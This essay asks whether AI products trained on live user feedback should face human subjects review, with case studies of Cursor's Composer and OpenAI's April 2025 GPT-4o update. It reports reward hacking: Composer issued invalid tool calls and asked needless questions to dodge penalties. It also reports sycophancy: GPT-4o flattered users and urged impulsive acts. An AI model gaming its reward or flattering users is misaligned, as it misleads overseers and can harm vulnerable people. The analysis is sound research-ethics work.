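# Should AI systems that learn from live user interactions fall under human subjects research review?

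## What US rules count as human subjects research

US federal rules define human subjects research as a systematic investigation that aims to produce generalizable knowledge (findings meant to hold beyond the people or setting studied) and gets its information from living people. Researchers may get that information by intervening in people's lives, interacting with them, or using private information that identifies them. At a university, such a study usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it starts. An IRB is a committee that can approve, change or reject a study, and many other countries call it an ethics committee. Researchers usually also need informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement from people who know the purpose, the risks and the alternatives.

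Companies that make AI products also study people. They watch what users do, collect their ratings and test competing versions on them, mostly without IRB approval or informed consent. Suppose a team wants to know whether people rely more on a chatbot's advice when its tone is warmer. Without telling the users, the team gives a warm version to half of 10,000 users and a plain version to the other half, then compares how often each group follows the advice. University psychologists with a federal grant could not start this study until an IRB approved it, and they would need either the users' consent or the IRB's permission to go without it. If the chatbot's owner ran the same test with its own money, the main federal research rule would require neither approval nor consent.

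### Three ways a product learns from its users

Online learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model based on its own users' behavior. The maker of Cursor, a coding assistant, has retrained a model every few hours on how programmers responded to its output. Preference tuning means training a model to produce answers that people rate higher or choose over others. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users this way in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. A deployment experiment is a test on real users of a live product, usually with different versions for different groups. An A/B test is a deployment experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares the outcomes. The warm-tone test is an A/B test, and so was Facebook's 2012 experiment with the emotional content of users' news feeds.

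US rules are much more lenient toward the use of existing records than toward interventions, so it matters whether a company is doing preference tuning, a deployment experiment, or online learning. Preference tuning can rely entirely on records of things people would have done anyway, while a deployment experiment changes what people see to find out how they react. Online learning does both in a loop, because each update changes the product and people's reactions to the changed product are used to make the next update.

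### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

The rules grew out of medical scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission stated those principles in the Belmont Report, dated April 18, 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes the report on its page *Read the Belmont Report*.

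The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. The duty to seek informed consent comes mainly from this principle. Beneficence means that researchers should avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms, which in practice requires weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. One of the commission's examples was the poor ward patients of the 19th and early 20th centuries, who served as subjects while the improvements in care went mostly to private patients.

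The commission also distinguished research from practice to determine which activities need committee review under these principles. The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalizable knowledge. A doctor who tries something new on a patient is not doing research just because the treatment is new. Under the report, an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, even if it is also practice.

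The warm-tone test is neither clearly practice nor clearly research. The company isn't acting solely for the good of each user, as a doctor would for a patient, and it may not be seeking general knowledge either, because it only needs to know which version to ship. Hospitals have a similar in-between category, quality improvement, which they usually treat as practice. In a footnote, the commission declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of medical and behavioral research, and it left the subject to a successor body.

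### The Common Rule's tests

The binding version of these ideas is the Common Rule, the federal regulation at 45 CFR 46, subpart A. It is called "common" because more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted it when HHS issued it in June 1991. Other agencies have joined since, including AmeriCorps (2024), the federal agency for volunteer service, whose rule took effect on November 29, 2024. The current text dates from a 2017 revision, according to *Revised Common Rule Resources*, a page of HHS's Office for Human Research Protections. The definitions below come from section 46.102 in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021).

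Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the definition explicitly includes development, testing and evaluation. It excludes four activities by name: journalism and similar scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal justice work, and national security operations. Product testing and marketing are not on that list, so they fall outside the rule only when they don't meet the general definition. That depends almost entirely on whether the knowledge they are designed to produce is "generalizable".

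University guidance differs on what counts as "generalizable." Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a training session from the IRB office at the University of California San Diego, gave the example of building a chatbot to teach French. If the bot will only ever work for its maker, the project is probably not generalizable. If it can help anyone learn French, it probably is, because it applies to a broad population. On that reading, nearly every consumer AI product would count as research. By contrast, the University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* generally excludes customer service surveys and marketing studies unless there is a clear intent to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

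Kearney's reading looks closer to the text. A product that works for many people is not itself a finding, and the Belmont commission's examples of generalizable knowledge were theories, principles and statements of relationships. But this reading has the odd consequence that two tests with the same users, screens and risks can be classified differently, because the definition depends on what the investigation is *designed* to do. The warm-tone test is research if the team wants to learn whether warmth makes people rely on machines, and probably not research if the team only wants to pick a tone.

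A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things. The investigator may obtain information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then use, study or analyze it. Or the investigator may obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information. The component terms have their own definitions:

- Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and also "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes.
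- Interaction means that the investigator communicates with the person or has some other personal contact with them.
- Private information includes behavior in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It also includes information that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record.
- Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is.

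Changing a chatbot's tone to see what users do is a small manipulation of their environment. It is less clear whether chatting with the bot counts as "interaction", since the bot is not an investigator, but either one is enough. A private conversation with a chatbot also looks much like information given for a specific purpose, and a company that holds the user's account can usually tell whose conversation it is.

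A study can involve human subjects even if its data contain no names. Identifiability matters only when the investigator uses private information without intervening or interacting with people. In Pratt's examples, an anonymous survey of students' political opinions involves human subjects because the survey is an interaction, but training a bias-detection algorithm on a dataset received without identifiers does not. By the same logic, a team that tunes a model on old, de-identified ratings is probably outside the definition, while a team that runs the warm-tone test as research is inside it even if no one learns the users' names.

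The University of Nebraska at Kearney takes the words "about whom" to mean that the data must concern the person, not something else, such as a product or service. Under that reading, asking librarians about the rising price of journals is not research on librarians. A thumbs-down on a wrong answer is arguably information about the answer, while how often someone follows bad advice given in a friendly voice is information about the person. Much preference data falls between the two, because a rating reflects both what the model wrote and what the rater likes. A company that uses ratings to fix errors can fairly call them data about its product, but that description becomes harder to defend once the company studies which users respond to flattery.

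Under the last definition, a study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. For someone who spends hours a day using software that its makers constantly adjust, "ordinary" risks might include some that would have seemed strange in 1991. A company could therefore argue that one more adjustment adds no risk beyond the ordinary. A critic could reply that a common practice can still be unsafe.

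### What a board decides, and when it can waive consent

An IRB has at least five members. At least one must come from a scientific field, at least one from outside science, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that the selection of subjects is fair. It also checks the arrangements for consent, privacy and, where appropriate, monitoring the data to keep subjects safe. It can require changes and can suspend a study associated with unexpected serious harm.

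Researchers must also get the board's approval before making later changes, unless a change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard. This is manageable for a clinical trial with a fixed protocol, but a board probably could not review every version of a model that changes every few hours. It could instead approve the updating procedure, with limits on what may change and a rule for when to stop, though it would then be approving versions that do not exist yet.

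Section 46.104 exempts eight categories of human subjects research from ordinary IRB review. The category closest to product testing is benign behavioral interventions with adults who agree in advance to take part and who supply information through spoken or written responses, data entry, or audio or video recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples include playing an online game. The study must also meet a privacy condition, which it can do by recording the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from SACHRP, the committee that advises the HHS secretary on human subjects research, described the exemption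 as meant for research where IRB review would probably add little protection.

In one of Pratt's examples, which fits the exemption, adults talk to an AI and to a researcher and try to guess which is the human. An unannounced A/B test does not qualify, even if it is harmless, because nobody agreed to it in advance. Researchers who want to mislead participants about a study's purpose can use the exemption only if the participants agreed beforehand that they would be unaware of it or misled about it. The exemption covers only adults, so a test on a product with teenage users would need some other basis.

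A separate exemption, for secondary research, fits preference tuning better. It covers the reuse of information collected for another purpose. One way to qualify is to record the information so that subjects can't readily be identified, make no contact with them and not try to re-identify them. Research on stored ratings could often meet those conditions.

A study that is not exempt may still go ahead without consent. Under section 46.116, an IRB can waive the consent requirement if it finds all of the following:

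- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the work with information in a non-identifiable form.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterward.

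The warm-tone test might well pass. Users who know that somebody is measuring their trust in a friendly chatbot will probably behave differently, so asking for consent first could spoil the result. The Belmont Report warns, though, against confusing disclosure that would invalidate a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. The condition on risk is harder to meet. A little extra trust is unlikely to hurt people who want recipes, but a tone that makes people readier to follow a wrong answer could injure someone asking whether to stop taking a medicine. A careful board would probably want health questions taken out of the test before granting any waiver.

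University scientists can therefore run some experiments on people without their knowledge, but they cannot decide alone that an experiment is harmless enough.

### Whose research the rules reach

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, once that agency has adopted the rule. It can apply to companies, because it defines an institution as any public or private entity. A firm that takes a federal grant for a study on people must get that study approved.

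But the obligation applies only to the funded study, not to the firm's other research. If the chatbot's owner wins a National Institutes of Health grant to study chatbots and loneliness, that study needs IRB review, but the warm-tone test, which another team at the company pays for out of subscription revenue, does not. In 2011 the government proposed covering every study at an institution with government funding, even a study that a drug company paid for, as Ghose reported in *An Overhaul for Human Research?*. The 2021 text contains no such requirement. Even if it did, the rule would not cover a company that took no federal money, and its main sanction, suspending or ending federal support, would not affect that company.

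Federal policy is moving toward less review. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a revision that would expand the exemptions for certain low-risk research and make small protocol changes easier to handle. Both changes would simplify review for a university team studying a live AI product. HHS had not published the proposal as of September 20, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) by Allison Gill, a newsletter writer who opposes the plan.

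Medical products are the main exception to the rule about funding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own human subjects regulations, which apply regardless of who funds the study. They cover clinical investigations, which are experiments involving a "test article", such as a drug or medical device, and at least one human subject. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of federal plans for clinical trials, describes institutions and independent IRBs that already review FDA-regulated studies with no federal funding. In *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022), the FDA proposed bringing its rules closer to the Common Rule. As of July 2026, its related plan to require a single IRB for studies at several sites was still pending.

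The FDA's rules have no set of exemptions comparable to the Common Rule's, as Pratt pointed out, so a low-risk study of a diagnostic AI can need board review when an equally low-risk study of a tutoring AI would not. Whether the FDA's rules cover software depends on its intended use. A program meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can count as a medical device, but a coding assistant does not.

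Some research that federal law doesn't cover is still reviewed because of university or journal policy. Many universities require review for all their human subjects research, regardless of funding. Many journals ask for confirmation that an ethics committee approved a study on people, or found it exempt, before they publish it. Journal policies don't affect a company that never submits papers, and a company that does submit them can choose which of its studies to write up. State law can reach further than federal law, as Maryland's does, and the Common Rule leaves such laws in force.

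### Four questions for any case

Whether a particular product's learning should go to an ethics board depends on four questions:

1. Is it research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge?
2. Is it about people, or only about the product?
3. Does any rule reach it, given who pays, what the product is for and where its users live?
4. Would review help?

The warm-tone test can be research about people and still fall outside every federal rule. A study can also fall under the Common Rule but gain almost nothing from it, which is why the exemptions exist.

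Whether review would help depends partly on what a board may consider. Under section 46.111, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as its effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady observed in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter section on AI in clinical trials, that this exclusion may keep boards from dealing with the harm that AI systems do to communities and wider social groups. They also cited their own earlier article, which argued that IRBs might not be the best body to oversee such trials. In the chatbot example, a board could protect the 10,000 people in the warm-tone test, but under the exclusion the effects on the millions who later get the winning version would probably fall outside its remit.

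## Cursor, a coding assistant retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a programming tool with built-in AI. Its makers have published accounts of how they retrained two of its models, Tab and Composer, on live users, which makes it a good first case for the four questions. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a task from a programmer, then reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14 and renamed the product Grok Build in the week of November 30. Tab and Composer learned from users under the old name.

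### How a keystroke becomes a reward

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing. Cursor uses these responses for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, gets a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Cursor releases a new version of the model to users, collects their responses to it, and uses those responses to train the next version.

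*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind RLinf, a training framework, rebuilt Cursor's method with an open-source coding plugin. Their modified plugin reports a success if the user presses Tab, and a failure if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. Users don't have to fill in a rating, and many probably wouldn't think of themselves as giving feedback. The team didn't have enough users for a live test, so they had another AI model score the suggestions, and their small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. That is decent evidence that the training step works, but not much evidence about how well it would work with live programmers, whose keypresses are a noisier signal.

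Engineers call this kind of training step a policy-gradient update. For any piece of code, the model assigns a probability to each suggestion it could make, and it picks one at random according to those probabilities. After the programmer responds, the update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior:

change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the suggestion

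The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that suggestion more likely. The baseline is roughly the expected reward, and subtracting it reduces noise. If the programmer accepts the suggestion, the reward is above the baseline and the model becomes more likely to suggest the same thing in similar code, whereas if the programmer ignores it, the model becomes less likely to. One response from a programmer changes almost nothing, so training combines a great many of them.

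The reward also determines how often Tab interrupts people. Suppose, for illustration, that an accepted suggestion scores +4, an ignored one scores −1, and showing nothing scores 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected score of 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 1/5, where the expected score is positive. If the penalty for an ignored suggestion doubles to −2, the expected score becomes 6p − 2 and the threshold rises to 1/3. With a reward of a for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of c for an ignored one, the threshold is c/(a + c). Whoever picks the real values is deciding how much distraction programmers will put up with.

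Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and ignored fewer. For example, if they had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and ignore about 49 instead of 70.

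A 28% higher accept rate does not mean 28% more help, because pressing Tab is only a rough sign that a suggestion was good. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites evidence that acceptance rates correlate strongly with how productive programmers feel. But *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites a finding that optimizing for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) contains a plausible reason, which is that a model rewarded for acceptances does better by offering a solution line by line than all at once.

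### The five-hour loop

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar approach for Composer. One cycle of the loop goes like this:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from these sessions, and converts the users' responses into rewards.
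3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the model should learn from responses to its own behavior rather than an older version's. Jackson and colleagues wrote that the signal is noisy even so, and that each update needs a large batch of data.

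Companies usually train coding models in simulated environments instead. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that makes eight attempts at each practice task, and a grader scores them. A live user normally responds to only one attempt, made on the user's actual work. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, pointed out in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a bad attempt in simulation only wastes some computing time. With real users, he said, "effectively you're doing A/B tests", so the model has to be decent before it reaches them.

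Cursor also ran A/B tests of improvements to Composer 1.5. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. The post includes no sample sizes, margins of error or test lengths, so it's hard to tell how reliable these results are. The measures are also ambiguous, because more edits will survive if the model attempts only easy ones, and a user who gives up sends no follow-up message.

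Other companies train this way too. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Taobao updated the model daily, rewarding it for clicks, and in a ten-day A/B test the daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. On the Sequoia podcast, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, recommended that any company train models if it uses AI heavily and has a product to optimize against.

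It isn't clear whether Cursor still runs the loop in its March form. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, using trillions of tokens of recorded sessions between developers and agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours, and does not mention live updates. Longer tasks would slow the loop anyway. Jackson and colleagues expected feedback to become rarer but clearer once agents worked for hours before returning to the user, and Cassano said the interval between updates would eventually have to grow.

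### Two faults that users met first

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues described two cases from the live training of Composer.

The first problem involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training code originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed task earned a penalty only if all its calls were valid. This pushed Composer toward issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

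The other fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so on a risky task it could avoid losing points by asking the user a clarifying question instead of writing code. Some questions are welcome, since many requests are ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

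Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in safeguard. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a fair engineering argument, but it means that users found the bugs by having their own work interrupted. Each of them probably lost only a few minutes and felt some irritation. Still, they ran this risk only because Cursor was learning from them, and research ethics is mostly about risks of that kind.

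### Is the loop research?

The loop is plainly a systematic investigation, because it has instruments, measures, comparison groups and a fixed procedure. It is harder to say whether its designers aim to produce generalizable knowledge.

Pratt considers a chatbot that helps anyone learn French probably generalizable. By that reasoning, Composer easily qualifies, because it helps anyone write software. But a product with many users still isn't a finding. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. By Pratt's reasoning, a model that works only for one bank's programmers would be less generalizable, and so less likely to need review, even though Cursor would be learning from a smaller group whose members are easier to identify.

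The published post is the better candidate for generalizable knowledge, unless the weights themselves count, as some writers on medical AI argue. It contains lessons for anyone who trains models on live users, such as the need for large batches and the greater risk of reward hacking. *AIGQ* goes further and presents its result as "a key insight for applying LLMs in recommendation".

Kaushik, Lipton and London, in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, quote guidance from Loyola University that comes close to saying that publishing product work turns it into research. Under that guidance, a project is human subjects research if the researchers will publish the data and they either interacted with people or had access to identifiable private information. Cursor's post would probably meet these criteria. The federal definition has no such rule about publication,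 and writing up a test afterward doesn't change its purpose if the company ran it to decide what to ship.

If Cursor's engineers set out from the start to learn whether live training works as a method, then at least the A/B tests were research. The work was probably mostly product development with a small amount of research in it. Under the Belmont Report, that small amount would be enough to send the whole activity to a review board.

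The next test, intervention or interaction, is easier. Each new checkpoint changes the user's working environment, and Cursor deploys it partly to see how people respond. Kaushik and colleagues divide this part of the definition by how researchers get information (through interaction, or through intervention, which is narrower) and what they do with it (use, study or analyze it). Cursor's A/B tests fit the narrowest combination, intervention plus analysis, because the company gave people different models and analyzed what they did. In a similar example from Pratt, researchers put scents in classrooms on exam day to see how students do. Pratt classes the scent as an intervention and the test scores as information about individuals. The training loop is closer to intervention plus *use*, because Cursor can feed responses into an update without anybody studying them.

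### Data about programmers, or only from them

The words "about whom" may be the hardest part of the definition to apply to Cursor. Kaushik and colleagues examined how this phrase applies to crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks such as labeling images for a training dataset. They argue that a crowdworker who labels data is usually not a human subject, because the labels come from the worker but are not about the worker.

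Their main argument is that whether a task makes someone a research subject shouldn't depend on who performs it. Researchers with small datasets often label the data themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own study. They add that if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one.

The same workers become subjects when researchers study how they behave. In one of the paper's examples, researchers asked crowdworkers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies each, then analyzed how deceptive behavior varied with age and gender. In another, researchers gave two groups of workers different instructions for writing questions to see how the instructions affected their behavior.

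When a programmer accepts a Tab suggestion, it is a lot like labeling the suggestion "correct". One of Cursor's own engineers, looking at the same file, could often have supplied that label instead. Doing so wouldn't make the engineer a research subject, so by the same reasoning it doesn't make the programmer one.

But some of what Cursor collects couldn't have come from an engineer, because only the user knows what they wanted or how many questions from an agent are too many. This is a large part of why Cursor trains on live sessions. Jackson and colleagues wrote that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that "the greatest difficulty lies in modeling the user". A dissatisfied follow-up message records a person's reaction, so comparing how often two groups send such messages is a study of how people react to two models. On balance, the training updates mostly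 use data *from* programmers, while the A/B tests produce at least some data *about* them.

University guidance doesn't settle the matter. Whittier College, which Kaushik and colleagues also quote, reads "about whom" much as the University of Nebraska at Kearney does, giving the example of interviews with students about cafeteria menus. Pratt leaves open a similar case, a survey of farm workers about their farm's use of antibiotics. But Pratt classifies interviewing adults to train an AI to speak like a human as human subjects research, though exempt from full review. If those adults are human subjects, it's hard to see why people whose work with a coding agent is used to train it would not be.

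Crowdworkers and Cursor's users also differ in how they would be protected if they aren't research subjects. Kaushik and colleagues would protect such crowdworkers through labor practices and workplace safety rules. Cursor's users are not workers, and those who subscribe pay Cursor. If they aren't research subjects, they are customers, with whatever protection they get from contracts, consumer and privacy law, and Cursor's training settings.

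A company can also affect whether a study needs review by dividing up the work. Kaushik and colleagues describe a loophole in which a research team collects data from people without analyzing anything about them, removes the names, and only later studies the people's behavior in the anonymous records. Neither step clearly needs review, although a single study that did both would. Suppose Cursor collected sessions to train Composer, de-identified them, and a year later asked which programmers accept faulty code without reading it. That study would be about people in the ordinary sense, but it would involve no new contact with them and no identifiable information. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards look at a whole portfolio of linked studies instead of one protocol at a time.

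None of this has legal effect for Cursor unless a federal agency funds the work.

### What a board could review

At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 4.8 versions of Composer a day, or about 1,750 a year. A board that met monthly would find some 146 new versions waiting at each meeting, nearly all of them already obsolete. It couldn't learn much from any one of them either, since an update is a small shift in a huge set of numbers. That leaves the updating procedure, and a useful protocol for it would have to cover at least the following:

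- **The reward.** Cursor would describe which user behaviors raise or lower the score, and what it does with data it discards. Both of Composer's known faults came from this part of the system.
- **Limits.** The protocol would specify whose sessions count, what the agent may do without asking (delete files, for instance), and which tests a checkpoint must pass before release.
- **Monitoring.** Cursor would track broken tool calls, editing rates and signs of dissatisfaction for each checkpoint, and check whether beginners fare worse than experts.
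- **A stopping rule.** Cursor might have to return to the previous checkpoint if, say, the editing rate fell 10% below its average for the past month.

A board probably would not have caught the two faults in advance. Throwing out malformed examples sounds like routine data cleaning, and most board members would have no reason to question it. Few machine learning researchers have experience with this kind of review. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading conferences from 2015 to 2020, of which 14 mentioned IRB review or an exemption. A board could more realistically have insisted on the monitoring and the stopping rule, so that a fault lasted hours instead of weeks. Cursor already had monitoring, which caught the problem with clarifying questions.

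Review could even have made things worse. An agent that asks too many questions is hardly an immediate hazard, so under a strict protocol, Cursor's users might have had to keep using the faulty agent until the board approved a new reward. A sensible board would give Cursor advance permission to return to an earlier checkpoint at any time, and to make small corrections to the reward as long as it reported them.

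A board would be most likely to change how Cursor handles consent. The loop probably poses minimal risk to most programmers, who can read an edit before they keep it. But the board probably couldn't waive consent on the grounds that getting it is impracticable, since Cursor could do the work with volunteers. RLinf proposes starting live training with users who opt in to experiments with new models. Volunteers may differ from other users, which would bias the results somewhat, but Cursor gets hundreds of millions of requests a day and could do without much of that data.

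A board would also need to see details that Cursor keeps private. Cassano said on the podcast that Cursor looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but would not describe the reward used in Composer's reinforcement learning. That reward is the main part of the procedure the board would be approving. Cursor's secrecy is understandable in a competitive business, but the board could read the details in confidence.

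The strongest reason to involve outsiders may be harms that build up slowly. As of March, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the automated tests before each release check the model rather than its effects on users. Programmers could gradually stop reading the code they accept, or lose the ability to write it themselves, while each checkpoint looked slightly better than the last. To detect such a change, Cursor could keep a group of consenting users on one fixed version for several months and compare their work with everyone else's. That would clearly be a study of people, and a review board would know how to assess it.

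## ChatGPT and the April 2025 update tuned on user ratings

A programmer can read an edit from Cursor before keeping it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job or stop taking a medicine often can't check the answer, and may prefer a bad answer to a good one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

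### How the ratings entered the reward

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers fine-tune a pre-trained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then train it by reinforcement learning, using reward signals based on whether its responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

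The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it isn't entirely clear how new this was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident, described the ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) took OpenAI's later post to mean that the company had never used the ratings this way before. He found that surprising, since OpenAI had collected them for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had used them before, but not as a separate reward signal.

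The weight on each signal matters as much as the signal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings make up more than one-third of the total, even if nobody intends to make the model flattering. OpenAI believes the update had a similar effect because its combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and added that changes to the chatbot's memory and training data may have contributed.

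### A version that won its test

OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before a full release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers made many versions of the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which came to be called HH, and were more likely to return each day.

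OpenAI's test judged the versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In hindsight, this was a flaw, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to earn them by flattery would also do well on the test. The results of the company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured flattery.

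Experienced OpenAI staff chat with each new model before launch, and some thought this one felt slightly off, although the numbers had not shown a problem. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post suggests. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

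OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce this behavior. On Monday, April 28, the company started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

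OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, called GG, which chief executive Sam Altman also counted among the updates that had made it too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases make it hard to treat flattery as merely annoying. But HH, the withdrawn update, was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them, and a count of cases doesn't establish how many crises would have happened anyway.

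### Why people reward flattery

In research on chatbots, sycophancy means affirming a user's beliefs or plans even when they are false or unwise. People often enjoy being affirmed, and they may rate an answer before they see its consequences or without noticing that it's wrong. OpenAI first attributed the update's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

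Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Then:

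new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap comes from the raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn choices between two answers into scores, raters who pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time create a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model used to agree with 20% of users' mistakes, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 5. Training multiplies the odds by about 7.6, so the model now agrees roughly two times in three. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model. (A thumbs-up is not a choice between two answers, so this is only an analogy for the April update.)

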